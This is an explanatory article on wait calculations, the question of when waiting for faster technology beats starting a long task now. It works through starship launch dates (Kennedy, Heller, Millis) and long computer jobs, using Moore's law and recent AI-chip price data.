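# Wait calculations: when waiting for better technology beats acting now

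## What a wait calculation is

A wait calculation compares starting a long task now with starting it later with better technology, to see which would finish first. The question comes up whenever a task takes so long that the tools for it improve a good deal in the meantime. The name comes from writing on interstellar travel, where a crew that spends centuries travelling to another star may arrive to find people who left long afterwards in a faster ship. Astronomers have worked out the same problem for computer programs that need years to run.

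Suppose a star is six light-years away, the fastest ship anyone can build today travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and the top speed engineers can achieve doubles every hundred years. One crew leaves now, another in 200 years and a third in 400.

| Ship | Leaves in year | Speed (share of light speed) | Years in flight | Arrives in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1% | 600 | 600 |
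| Second | 200 | 4% | 150 | 350 |
| Third | 400 | 16% | 37.5 | 437.5 |

The second crew arrives first. It passes the first ship in year 267, less than halfway to the star, and has been living at the destination for fifty years when the third ship leaves. The third ship is by far the fastest, but it arrives 87 years after the second because its crew waited an extra 200 years to shorten the flight by about 112 years. The first crew would have arrived sooner by waiting, because a 200-year delay would have shortened its flight by 450 years.

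The job length, N, is the time the task would take with today's technology, here 600 years. The wait, s, is the time between now and the start. The finishing time, T, is the wait plus the time the task then takes, which is 600, 350 and 437.5 years for the three crews. N is the same for all three, and each crew chooses only its wait.

The best wait is the one that gives the earliest finish. In this example it is about 206 years, and a crew that left then would arrive about six weeks before the second ship. The break-even wait is the longest one that still finishes no later than starting now. Here it is just under 590 years, almost the whole length of the first ship's voyage. A crew that left then would make the crossing in ten years and arrive at the same time as the first ship.

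Waiting does not always save time. If the star were only one light-year away, today's ship would get there in 100 years. A crew that waited a century for a ship twice as fast would fly for 50 years and arrive in year 150, and shorter waits would also delay arrival. Waiting saves time only if the job is long compared with the time the technology takes to improve, so the calculation needs a unit for the pace of improvement.

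### Doubling times and e-folding times

The speed of the ships in the example grows exponentially, by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is 100 years. The mathematics of waiting is simpler with a longer unit, the e-folding time, in which speed grows by a factor of e (about 2.72).

An e-folding time is the doubling time divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Computing is the standard example. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, which gives an e-folding time of 26 months. The ships, with their doubling time of 100 years, have an e-folding time of 144 years.

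Computers would take 26 months to double in speed if they gained the same amount every month, at today's pace. Because each month's gain builds on the last, they double in 18 months instead. The growth rate, g, is one divided by the longer time, so 26 months gives about 3.8 per cent a month, and 144 years gives about 0.7 per cent a year.

### Where the idea came from

The idea appeared in fiction first. Paul Gilster, who runs a website on deep-space exploration, retells an early example in Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the ‘Wait Equation’* (2022). In Bernhard Kellermann's *The Tunnel*, the bestselling novel in Germany in 1913, crews dig for 24 years to join Europe and the United States under the Atlantic. Two years later, the first train makes the crossing in 24 hours, compared with a week by ocean liner, but hardly anyone wants to board it. Aircraft improved so much during the digging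 that passengers now fly between New York and Berlin in less than a day. Because a different technology can overtake the one being built, a wait calculation should consider how quickly the task could be done by any means. The progress of one kind of machine can be a poor guide to that.

Science fiction writers applied the problem to interstellar travel. In Don Wilcox's story "The Voyage That Lasted 600 Years" (1940), a ship carries generations of passengers to a distant planet, where the last of them find a colony already founded by people who came on faster ships. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding*, suggested a similar plot to A. E. van Vogt, who then wrote "Far Centaurus" (January 1944). Van Vogt's crew sleeps through most of a 500-year flight to Alpha Centauri and wakes to find that people already live there and that the trip from Earth now takes three hours.

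"Far Centaurus" became the usual shorthand for the problem among people who study starships professionally. In Centauri Dreams' *Remembering 'Far Centaurus'* (2004), Gregory Matloff, who wrote a handbook on starflight, recalls a graph of human speed against time that the physicist and novelist Robert Forward used to draw. Forward argued that if the trend held, a crew that left today on a thousand-year voyage would arrive after one that left a century later and took a hundred years, and would probably find the destination already settled. The stories and the graph give a reason to wait but no departure date.

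The date comes from a short, humorous paper by Gottbrath and four other astronomers at the University of Arizona, who wrote it in two days, according to a footnote. They asked whether someone with a fixed budget and a very long calculation should buy a computer now, or go to the beach for a while and buy a faster one later. They called the wait "slack time" and showed that a large enough calculation has one best amount of it. The letters N and s are their notation. The argument is sound, and only the figure of 18 months is specific to computers.

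At about the same time, the propulsion researcher Marc Millis coined a gloomier phrase for the starship problem, the "incessant obsolescence postulate". It holds that whenever anyone launches an interstellar probe, a later one will reach the destination sooner and with more modern equipment (Millis 2011, *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*). The novelist David Brin called the problem "Zeno's paradox in reverse", after the Greek puzzle in which a fast runner can never catch a slow one.

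Taken literally, the postulate is false for the ships in the table, because no later ship overtakes a crew that leaves in year 206. Millis accepts that this kind of obsolescence eventually ends, and he calls it a postulate because he does not regard it as a law.

The commonly used terms "incentive trap" and "wait calculation" come from Andrew Kennedy's 2006 paper *Interstellar Travel*, which separated two ideas that earlier writers had conflated. The incentive trap is the tendency never to set out because leaving later always promises a faster trip. The wait calculation lets voyagers avoid this trap by finding the best departure date, which exists if growth is steady. Kennedy argued that once that date arrives, it is irrational to keep waiting for fear of being overtaken.

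When Centauri Dreams described the paper, one reader likened its argument to Columbus staying in port because somebody would one day invent the jet airliner. Kennedy complained in the discussion that almost everyone had missed the point. He was offering a way to calculate how long to wait, and the answer is a definite number of years.

Later work has kept Kennedy's terms. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017), René Heller asked the same question about a real proposal, a light-driven sail that would reach Alpha Centauri 20 years after launch. In *The Wait Calculation* (2013), Kennedy extended his argument to the economics of settling other star systems, where the departure date becomes one of the settlers' main risks.

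### What the simplest version assumes

The result for the three crews depends on five simplifying assumptions. Most disagreement about wait calculations is about whether one of them holds in a given case.

1. Progress comes from outside. Other people improve the technology at the same pace whether or not the one who waits does anything. An astronomer waiting for a faster computer is in this position, because chip makers will not miss one customer. A civilisation waiting for a faster starship is not. One of the readers who answered Kennedy had run a year-long computation in 1982 that his cheap home machine could later finish in under two hours, and he drew the moral himself: waiting had worked for him because he did not make the hardware. If every buyer held off until next year, sales would collapse and next year's computers would never appear.

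2. The project is locked in. Whoever starts must finish with the technology they started with. Starships are the natural example, and Kennedy (2013) builds on it: once voyagers leave, their technology stands still while their supplies run down. The Arizona astronomers likewise imagined a user who buys one machine and runs it to the end. In real life that user could move the half-finished calculation to a new computer, and much of the case for waiting would go.

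3. Only the finishing date matters. The cost of the project, the quality of the result and anything learned on the way all count for nothing. Millis thinks this the weakest point in the whole worry about obsolescence, which troubles only those who treat interstellar flight as a race. For someone whose aim is to leave Earth as early as possible, being overtaken is no loss, and someone who wants to push the technology forward should launch soon and often. Speed can even spoil the result. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) credited Heller with the observation that a slower probe would have longer to photograph a planet as it went past.

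4. Growth is known. The one who waits can say in advance how fast the technology will be in any future year. Growth need not be steady for this, and Kennedy told his critics that he had done the sums for accelerating growth as well. It does have to be predictable, and his readers could not agree on a forecast even roughly. One expected technology to be doubling every few weeks by 2030, while another replied that by the same reasoning his granddaughter would be ten feet tall before she was ten. Kennedy's own confidence rests on economic history. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) sets out his examples, among them Europe's recovery from the Black Death, and Gilster, a medievalist by training, finds the optimism hard to swallow. The examples do suggest that economies recover from terrible shocks. They are much weaker evidence that the speed of spacecraft will double on schedule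 for several centuries.

5. Nobody interferes. No rival takes the prize during the wait, no disaster ends the project, and no later government cancels it. A reader of Kennedy's argument remarked that if NASA had held out for better technology before going to the Moon, a change in the political winds might have stopped it from going at all. Setting out early is no protection either, if the project needs support from home along the way. In Forward's novel *Rocheworld* a political faction on Earth debates switching off the laser that an approaching starship needs in order to brake.

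The failures can favor starting either earlier or later. The case for starting early is stronger if progress depends on the one who waits, or if the project can adopt better equipment along the way. If growth is faster than forecast, a crew that left on the supposedly best date may find that it left too soon. Kennedy pointed out that voyagers could infer the error from what they found on landing. A crew that left well before the best date should arrive at a settled planet. If the planet is empty, growth at home must have slowed or stopped, and the crew should expect to be alone for some time.

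### Why the question arises for an AI

An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake. A convergent instrumental goal is useful for so many final goals that agents with very different aims would all pursue it. Money is an example, since a person who wants to fund a hospital and a person who wants to buy a yacht both have a reason to get some.

Better technology also looks like a convergent goal of an advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists it as one under the name "technological perfection". An AI with a very large task would then face much the same choice as the three crews. It could begin with the means it has, or spend time on better means and begin later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the length of the job and the rate of improvement. The first assumption on the list is the most obviously doubtful here. The crews could wait at home while engineers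 built them a faster ship, but an AI that wanted technology beyond anything people were working on would have to develop it itself, using time and resources that could have gone into the task.

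## The rule for when to start a long job

The starship table compared only three departure dates. If the technology improves at a steady exponential rate, a short formula gives the best start date for any job from its length N and the growth rate g.

### Deriving the rule

After a wait of s, the technology is faster by a factor of exp(g·s), where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. A job that would take N today then takes N·exp(−g·s). Adding the wait gives the finishing time:

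T = s + N·exp(−g·s)

Each day of waiting adds a day to the first term and cuts the second term, the length of the job, by a fixed percentage. That cut saves a lot of time while the job is long but very little once it is short, so T may fall at first but must eventually rise.

A long job is worth delaying as long as one more day of waiting shortens it by more than a day. If computers get faster by a fraction g each day, a one-day delay shortens a job that would take R days today by about g·R days. Under the 18-month version of Moore's law, g is about 0.13 per cent. A day's wait shortens a 2,000-day calculation by about two and a half days, so its owner should keep waiting. It shortens a 400-day calculation by only half a day, so its owner should start at once. The break-even length is 1/g, or one e-folding time.

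Calculus confirms this and supplies the dates. The rate at which T changes as the wait grows is

dT/ds = 1 − g·N·exp(−g·s)

With no wait at all this is 1 − gN. A short wait therefore brings the finish forward only if N is longer than 1/g. For such a job, setting dT/ds to zero gives exp(−g·s) = 1/(gN), and the rest follows, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

best wait = ln(gN)/g

length of the job when it starts = N × 1/(gN) = 1/g

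finishing time = (1 + ln gN)/g

Because dT/ds increases with s, T has a single minimum. After the best start date, each day of delay makes the job finish later.

The second result does not depend on N, so a ten-year job and a thousand-year job, each started on its own best date, run for the same length of time. The longer job just starts later. Doubling the size of a job makes both its best starting date and its finishing date one doubling time later. If Moore's law holds for long enough, a calculation that would take today's computer a thousand years is best started in a little over 13 years and will finish about 15 years and five months from now. Someone with a fixed deadline can solve the last formula for the largest job that will be ready in time.

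### The 26-month threshold

Gottbrath and colleagues reached the same results by starting with the break-even wait. They set the finishing time equal to N and rearranged. With time in months and speed doubling every 18 months, this gives

N = s / (1 − 2^(−s/18))

As the wait s shrinks towards zero, N approaches the e-folding time of 26 months. For a job shorter than that, any wait delays the finish. The astronomers found this reassuring, because without such a minimum waiting would always be better and nobody would ever get anything done.

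They then calculated that a one-year delay is best for a job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer. A year later, the same money buys a machine 1.59 times as fast, which does the job in 26 months. Including the wait, the work takes about 38 months and ends 3.25 months, or about 8 per cent, sooner than if it had begun at once. The astronomer is also free to do other things during the first year.

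The paper illustrates a break-even wait with a job that would take about 40 months if started now. Waiting 25 months, buying a new computer and computing for another 15 would finish it at the same time, so 25 months is the longest wait that doesn't delay the result. The best wait is less than half that, about 11 months. The paper notes that a ten-month wait beats both plans and gives the saving over an immediate start as five months. The five-month figure seems to be a misreading of the graph, since the paper's own formula gives 2.8 months, and no wait could save much more than that.

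The gap between the best wait and the break-even wait widens as jobs get longer. For a 30-month job, the best wait is about four months and the break-even wait is about eight. Waiting four months saves only about eight days, so anyone with a job just above the threshold can reasonably ignore the question of whether to wait.

### A ten-year calculation

Waiting saves much more time for a calculation that would take 120 months on today's computer. The best wait is about 40 months. By then the same money buys 4.6 times the speed, so the calculation runs for 26 months and finishes in about month 66, four and a half years earlier than if it had started at once.

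| Start (month) | Months of computing | Finish (month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | 76 | 88 |
| 24 | 48 | 72 |
| 40 | 26 | 66 |
| 60 | 12 | 72 |
| 90 | 4 | 94 |

The break-even wait is almost 119 months. Someone could wait nearly ten years, buy a computer about five weeks before the first machine was due to finish, and still complete the job at the same time.

Suppose that six people each start this calculation on a different date in the table. The person who starts in month 40 catches up with the first starter in month 51, when each has done about 42 per cent of the work. The first starter finishes last. The person who starts in month 12 finishes after those who start in months 24, 40 and 60, but before the one who starts in month 90. The job takes 26 months if it is started in month 40, and from then on anyone who starts later also finishes later.

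People finish any job shorter than 1/g in the order in which they start it. With longer jobs, a later starter may finish first. Gottbrath and colleagues concluded that the shorter calculations "should have been started in the past", though they decided in a footnote not to pursue this possibility of "anti-slack". The formula gives the starting date. For a 13-month job, the best wait is minus 18 months. Someone who started then, on a machine half as fast, would need 26 months and finish eight months from now instead of 13.

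Starting a job a year too early delays the finish by only 3.25 months, and starting a year too late delays it by about 2.4 months. These delays are the same for every job whose best start date is at least a year away. The best date for a 41.2-month job is a year away, so waiting until then finishes it 3.25 months sooner than starting today. A mistaken growth forecast is a separate problem and can do more damage.

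The paper also concludes more broadly that researchers make the best use of improving computers by always choosing problems that will run for 26 months. This does not follow from the formula, which gives the best starting date for a job that someone already wants to do. For a 26-month job, that date is today. The formula doesn't show that such a job is more valuable than a dozen short ones, or that a researcher should turn down a three-week calculation because somebody could have run it earlier.

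### Wall-clock time and repairs

The rule reappears in *Simulations* (2012), Cambridge chemist Daan Frenkel's guide for scientists who simulate the behaviour of molecules. Frenkel considers a problem just beyond the reach of existing computers. One group starts a huge calculation, hoping to solve the problem first, while its competitors wait for a faster machine. He assumes that the first group has unlimited use of the most powerful computer available when it starts and, "somewhat unrealistically" as he admits, never upgrades it.

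The early group wins if the calculation takes less than 2.17 years, the same 26-month threshold as before. If it takes five years, the competitors win. They should start after about 1.8 years and will finish just before the end of the fourth year. Frenkel advises against buying a computer for a calculation that will take several years.

He stresses that he means wall-clock time. Processor time, the total that all the processors spend working, can be far longer. Travis Metcalfe's doctoral project at the University of Texas illustrates the difference. In *Computational Asteroseismology* (2001), Metcalfe compared the flickering of a white dwarf, the hot remnant of a dead star, with computer models of its interior. One test of his method needed about 2.5 million models, and a single PC took about a minute per model, or nearly five years in total. Under the rule, the owner of one PC should have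 waited about 20 months before starting.

Metcalfe instead linked 64 cheap PCs for around $25,000. Together they worked about 60 times as fast as one, which cuts the same test to roughly a month, far below the threshold. The job length in the formula therefore depends on the budget as well as on the amount of calculation. *The Future of Computational Asteroseismology* likewise recommends parallel computing as a way around the limits of Moore's law. Parallel computing works only if the calculation can be split into pieces. Metcalfe's could, because no model needed the result of another running at the same time. A simulation in which every step depends on the one before gains much less from extra machines.

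Metcalfe knew the Arizona paper and accepted its rule. He reported that his own calculations took less than 26 months, so he was better off starting at once than waiting a year. But he objected that the rule leaves out the cost of keeping a machine running. Over three years, six power supplies failed and damaged other parts of their PCs, and ten more failed without doing further harm. At that rate, a 26-month job on 64 such machines should have about a dozen breakdowns.

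He learned from the failures to pay for quality. He had bought the cheapest parts for the first 32 PCs, and their power supplies kept failing about once every two months. The 32 with better parts never needed a replacement. He also wished he had used fewer machines and spent a few hundred dollars more on circuit boards that would accept faster processors later. He concluded that anyone building such a computer should budget time as well as money.

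These costs affect the best starting date in different ways. Repairs that take the same share of working time on every machine have the same effect as a longer job. Losing a tenth of the time would lengthen the best wait by a little under three months. Newer machines may also need fewer repairs because they have fewer parts, which strengthens the case for waiting. By 2001 processors were four times as fast as when Metcalfe finished building, and he reckoned that 16 of them could replace his 64. If assembling the machine takes a month whenever the work starts, it has no effect on the best date. Parts that the owner can keep through a later upgrade favor starting early, because less of the first purchase is wasted.

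### The threshold at recent rates of progress

The 26-month threshold is based on computing speed doubling every 18 months, and Frenkel warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. He also estimated that speed had grown by a factor of 10^15 over the previous 60 years. That is a doubling about every 14 months, which would make the threshold 21 months. Much of the recent gain, however, came from running more processors in parallel, whereas a buyer with a fixed budget needs the rate at which computing per dollar grows.

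Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives such a rate for AI chips. Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the inflation-adjusted amount that buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI's regularly updated *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the same estimate. At this rate, the e-folding time is about two and a half years, so a job is worth delaying only if it would take longer than that if started now.

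Most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. The table applies each rate to the 120-month job.

| Rate of improvement | Doubling time | Threshold (months) | Best wait for a 120-month job | Finish (month) |
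|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, high estimate (66% a year) | 1.4 years | 24 | 38 | 62 |
| Moore's law, as Gottbrath and colleagues took it | 1.5 years | 26 | 40 | 66 |
| AI chips, central estimate (49% a year) | 1.7 years | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Machine-learning GPUs, earlier estimate | 2.07 years | 36 | 43 | 79 |
| AI chips, low estimate (36% a year) | 2.3 years | 39 | 44 | 83 |
| Top GPUs, earlier estimate | 2.95 years | 51 | 44 | 95 |

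From the top of the table to the bottom, the threshold more than doubles and the job finishes almost three years later, but the best wait changes by only about six months. Fast growth soon shrinks the job to the length at which its owner should start, while under slow growth a long wait would bring too little improvement to make up for the delay. The best wait can never exceed N/e, about 37 per cent of the job length, at any growth rate. For a 120-month job that maximum is 44 months, and the best waits at all six rates are close to it.

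Gains can be too uneven for a single annual rate to describe. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A job's owner who assumed the first rate was permanent would have calculated a threshold of about 17 years, compared with about 17 months at the second rate.

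When progress comes in jumps, waiting between them gains almost nothing, so the sensible choice is to start now or just after the next jump. If a machine k times as fast per dollar will be on sale after a wait of w, waiting finishes the job sooner only if N is longer than w/(1 − 1/k). Someone who bought Nvidia's H100 chip in the second quarter of 2023 could have waited a year and got about 10 per cent more performance for the money, but only a job longer than 11 years would have finished sooner. Early in 2024, buyers were nine months away from Blackwell chips with 1.9 times the performance per dollar, so any job longer than about 19 months would have finished sooner if they had waited.

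Epoch AI's figures describe the chips' theoretical peak performance, which can be quite different from what a particular program gets. They also leave out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which tracks a similar measure, warns that purchase prices exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Metcalfe worried about the same kind of costs on a much smaller scale. Software improves too, and according to Frenkel, new methods have sometimes sped up simulations even more than new hardware has. He thought that a scientist in the 1960s could have predicted fairly accurately how large a simulation today's computers would manage, but could not have foreseen the new methods. Gains from software may therefore justify a longer wait than the chip figures suggest, but nobody can predict when they will come.

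Prices can also rise during the wait. In August 2026, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that servers containing Nvidia's AI chips would cost over 15 per cent more in many cases from early 2027, because memory chips had become so expensive (The Straits Times, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*). Memory for home computers had also risen in price. A 32-gigabyte kit sold for around $392 that month, up from $110 to $140 a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*, 2026). If performance per dollar would otherwise grow by 49 per cent a year, a 15 per cent price rise cancels about four months of progress, which weakens the case for waiting but doesn't remove it.

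Rising prices temporarily removed the case for waiting for people who rent their chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Most of the market had expected rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. If a renter with a fixed monthly budget had a job that would have taken 12 months from October, the same budget paid for only 72 per cent as many chips by March, so the job would take almost 17 months, on top of the five already lost. Newer chips might have given better value, but SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When the price of computing rises faster than its performance, g is negative and waiting lengthens the job itself,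 so the best wait is zero even for a job of 120 months.

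## When to launch a starship

For a starship, the job length is the travel distance divided by the speed of today's fastest ship. The growth rate is a forecast that has to hold for decades or centuries. Kennedy and Heller both calculated launch dates, but their growth rates differ by a factor of nearly seven.

### Kennedy's trip to Barnard's Star

Kennedy's example is a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. In the Centauri Dreams account, a ship leaving now would travel at 150 kilometres per second and take 12,000 years. If the available speed doubles every 100 years, a crew that waits 690 years can cross in 100 and will arrive 790 years from now. The crew would arrive soonest by leaving slightly earlier, after about 638 years, when the trip has shrunk to 144 years. That is the time it takes the available speed to grow by a factor of e. Kennedy puts the best plan at a wait of about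 635 years and a journey of 145, or 780 years in all.

Kennedy's answer to the incentive trap is that the incentive to travel turns from negative to positive on the best departure date. Repeating the calculation later doesn't change that date. A civilisation that does so a century from now will have a ship that needs 6,000 years for the trip and will find that the best wait is 538 years, which ends in the same year as before. If growth is steady, people who follow the rule will eventually leave.

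The people who eventually launch the ship will not be the ones who first calculated when to leave. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that postponing a trip until after your own death is the same as deciding to do nothing, because later generations will make up their own minds. That is a fair point about planning. Kennedy's result gives people today a reason not to launch a slow ship in the hope of arriving first, but it cannot commit anyone to launching a fast one in the 27th century.

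As with a long calculation, a mistimed start does little harm. On these figures, compared with a crew that leaves on the best date, one that leaves a century too early arrives 44 years later, and one that leaves a century too late arrives 28 years later. Ships sent out over those two centuries would all arrive within 44 years of one another. Kennedy suggested that a civilisation that can afford several launches could use this to persuade people to go, by telling them that others would either be there to welcome them or be following close behind with newer technology.

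He also advised against waiting for a breakthrough. In his view, overall growth is the sum of progress in many connected fields, and a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the total rate much. If growth falters, the people who keep waiting lose most. If it stops in year 400, when the trip takes 750 years, a crew that leaves in year 638 as originally planned gets the same ship and arrives 238 years later than it could have.

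### What grows by 1.4 per cent a year

Kennedy links the 635-year wait to growth of "about 1.4% per annum". But a speed growing at that rate would double in 50 years, and his figures require a doubling time of 100. His 2013 paper explains the difference by applying the 1.4 per cent to the power available for travel. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so speed grows about half as fast as power, by 0.7 per cent a year, and doubles in almost exactly 100 years.

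The later paper also starts from a more realistic speed, one 20,000th of the speed of light, or about 15 kilometres per second. At that speed, a trip begun today would take 120,000 years. The best plan is then to wait about 967 years and travel for 144, a total of 1,111 years. The tenfold reduction in starting speed adds about 330 years because speed must double a little over three more times. If power grows by 2 per cent a year, the wait falls to 716 years and the journey to 100. A change of 0.6 percentage points in the growth forecast thus moves the departure by about 250 years, far more than the 100-year error that did little harm above.

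*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* gives a third figure, putting Kennedy's minimum at 712 years from 2006. It starts from the speed of the New Horizons probe to Pluto and treats the 1.4 per cent as growth in speed. Those inputs would give a total of a little over 600 years, and growth of 1.4 per cent in power would give about 1,100, so 712 matches neither. Kennedy himself gives the figures of 635 and 145 years, and they agree with the arithmetic.

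One reader who discussed Kennedy's paper asked how the calculation would change if a ship driven by nuclear explosions could reach 5 per cent of light speed with near-term technology. The ship would reach Barnard's Star in 120 years, which is below the 144-year threshold, so at Kennedy's growth rate the crew should leave as soon as the ship is ready.

### Two centuries of speed records

Heller took his growth rate from historical records. Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive of 1804 travelled at about one metre per second, and in 2015 the Voyager 1 probe was leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second. Speed had grown 17,000-fold in 211 years, doubling every 15 years on average. That is 4.72 per cent a year, which gives an e-folding time of just under 22 years, compared with Kennedy's 144.

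A trip is not worth delaying if it would take less time than a threshold Heller calls the incentive travel time. A trip that would take 100 years if it left now is worth delaying by 33 years, after which it would take 22 years and end in year 55. The nuclear-driven ship should leave at once under Kennedy's assumption but wait about 37 years under Heller's.

### The limit set by light

The speed of light hardly matters at Kennedy's growth rate, because his crew leaves at about 4 per cent of it. With an e-folding time of 22 years, the same crew should leave at 28 per cent of light speed, and the simple rule would require a faster-than-light ship for any star more than 22 light-years away.

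Heller's correction is to let energy keep growing and work out the speed from it. At low speeds, a speed that doubles every 15 years implies that the energy behind each kilogram doubles every seven and a half. Heller assumes that the energy continues to grow at this pace. Relativity then gives the speed v of a probe of mass m, with c for the speed of light:

kinetic energy = mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

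Doubling the kinetic energy of a probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed raises its speed by 41 per cent. At 80 per cent of light speed, doubling the energy raises the speed by only about 13 per cent, to 90 per cent, and no amount of energy brings the probe to light speed.

Later gains in energy therefore add less speed, and the best launch date comes earlier, though only slightly for nearby stars. Heller considered a ten-gram probe to Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, starting from a time when the trip would take 100 years. The correction shortens the best wait from 33.1 years to 32.8. The probe leaves at 19.6 per cent of light speed and takes about 22 years, almost exactly one e-folding time. Heller found the same launch speed whatever initial speed he assumed, so there is no point in waiting longer once a probe can go that fast.

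The result is close to the target of Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to use lasers on Earth to push gram-sized probes on thin sails to 20 per cent of light speed. Heller presents the agreement as support for the target, but the agreement depends heavily on the growth rate. He allows an error of five years either way in the doubling time. If speed doubles every 20 years, the best launch speed for Alpha Centauri is about 15 per cent of light speed, and if it doubles every ten years, about 28 per cent. At Kennedy's growth rate, the best launch speed is only 3 per cent.

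Heller then asked when probes should leave for other stars once they can travel at 20 per cent of light speed, if the energy used to propel them keeps growing at the historical rate. These are three of the ten star systems he considered, with years counted from the day that speed becomes available.

| Star system | Distance (light-years) | Best launch (year) | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Arrival (year) | Arrival if launched in year 0 |
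|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.3 | 0 | 20% | 22 | 22 |
| Sirius | 8.6 | 13 | 36% | 37 | 43 |
| 70 Ophiuchi | 16.6 | 25 | 57% | 54 | 83 |

Under the simple rule, every trip would last 22 years. But the trip to 70 Ophiuchi takes 29, because a 22-year crossing would require 77 per cent of light speed, and waiting for the extra energy is not worthwhile. The best launch dates for all ten systems fall within 25 years of the first. Heller concluded in 2017 that people could reach all ten within a century if probes reached 20 per cent of light speed within 45 years.

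The speed of light also limits how long a probe is at risk of being overtaken, whatever the growth rate. A probe travelling to Alpha Centauri at 20 per cent of light speed arrives in 21.5 years, while light takes 4.3, so nothing that leaves more than a little over 17 years after the probe can pass it. Slow ships are at risk for much longer. Kennedy's crew, on a 144-year voyage over six light-years, could still be overtaken by a ship that left 137 years after them.

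### One curve from locomotives to Voyager

Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and he warns that small changes in a growth rate dramatically change the forecast. He is less worried about the two speeds that determine the curve, because doubling or halving either changes the doubling time by only about a year.

The date of the second speed matters more. Heller plots Voyager 1 at 2015, but the probe left Earth in 1977 and got a large part of its speed from Jupiter's gravity soon afterwards. If the curve ends at the launch instead, the record speed doubled about every 12 years until 1977, and no later probe has left the solar system faster. Had that pace continued, the record would now be about 270 kilometres per second instead of 17.

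The Parker Solar Probe has moved much faster than Voyager without breaking this record. In late 2024 it passed the Sun at 191.2 kilometres per second, fast enough to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, in about 6,600 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025). But the probe reached that speed by falling towards the Sun. It loses most of it on the way out and stays in orbit, so this speed cannot be the starting speed in a wait calculation.

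Heller points out that engineers have got past supposed limits before. People once feared that passengers would lose consciousness above running speed, and later that vibration near the speed of sound would destroy any aircraft. These examples give reason to doubt that some obstacle will stop progress for good, but they don't explain why the record has stood for nearly fifty years. A forecast based on the whole curve can't be used to determine whether progress has paused or ended.

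Starshot, by contrast, would be about 150 years ahead of the curve if it worked as planned. Its target speed is 20 per cent of light speed, and when Heller wrote, its launch was planned for around 2040. The curve gives about 54 kilometres per second for that year, roughly a thousandth of the target, and does not reach the target until 2191. Anyone relying on the trend alone would therefore plan to launch in the 2190s, while Starshot's first probe would reach Alpha Centauri in the early 2060s. Kennedy thought a leap of this size unlikely, and a proposal does not refute him, but it does show how much a forecast of steady growth can miss if someone finds a different way to reach high speeds.

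Most of the increase in speed would come from making the probe lighter. Voyager 1 has a mass of 723 kilograms, about 72,000 times that of Heller's ten-gram probe, so Starshot would travel 3,500 times as fast with only about 180 times Voyager's kinetic energy. The Three Gorges Dam in China, at full power and with no losses, could supply that energy in about 14 minutes. But a ship carrying Kennedy's settlers would have to be far heavier, so a speed record set by a very light probe is of little use in predicting when they could leave.

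### Energy as the limit

A forecast based on energy takes account of mass. Millis found the world's energy production grew by an average of 1.89 per cent a year from 1980 to 2007. To estimate how much of it people would spend on a starship, he compared the energy used to launch the Space Shuttle with total US energy consumption. The Shuttle's share peaked in 1985 at a little over one millionth. He assumed the world would devote the same share of its energy to an interstellar mission, and asked when that would be enough.

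Millis considered two missions. One is a 25,000-tonne colony ship for 500 people that leaves the solar system at 42 kilometres per second with no particular destination. The other is a ten-tonne probe that travels to Alpha Centauri in 71 years, brakes, and sends back data that take four more years to arrive. Millis wanted the probe to stop because it would otherwise fly past at 6 per cent of light speed and be close to the star for less than five hours.

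With perfectly efficient propulsion, the colony ship could leave around 2200 and the probe around 2500. With an advanced rocket, those dates would slip to about 2500 and 2600. The probe is tiny, but it leaves later because it travels more than 400 times as fast as the colony ship, and energy rises with the square of speed. The world's energy supply would have to reach about 5,000 times its 2007 level before the permitted share could bring the probe to that speed and slow it down again.

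The dates are very uncertain. Growth varied so much from year to year that Millis repeated the calculation with rates of 3.62 and 0.16 per cent, one standard deviation either side of the average. The colony ship's departure, even with ideal propulsion, then falls between 2106 and 4220. He took some reassurance from two earlier studies, which used different methods and also put the first interstellar mission about two centuries away. But those studies date from 1968 and 1982, and he presented his own in 2010, so a two-century wait counted from the first study would end 42 years before one counted from his.

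Millis's dates are the earliest at which each mission becomes possible. He had meant to add a wait calculation in terms of energy but did not finish it in time. The rule gives a rough version if we assume that a fixed share of the world's energy goes to a ship of fixed mass. Speed then grows at half the percentage rate of energy, so the three forecasts can be compared.

| Forecast | What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time of speed (years) | Threshold for waiting (years) |
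|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Power available for travel | 1.4% | 100 | 144 |
| Millis | World energy production | 1.89% | 74 | 107 |
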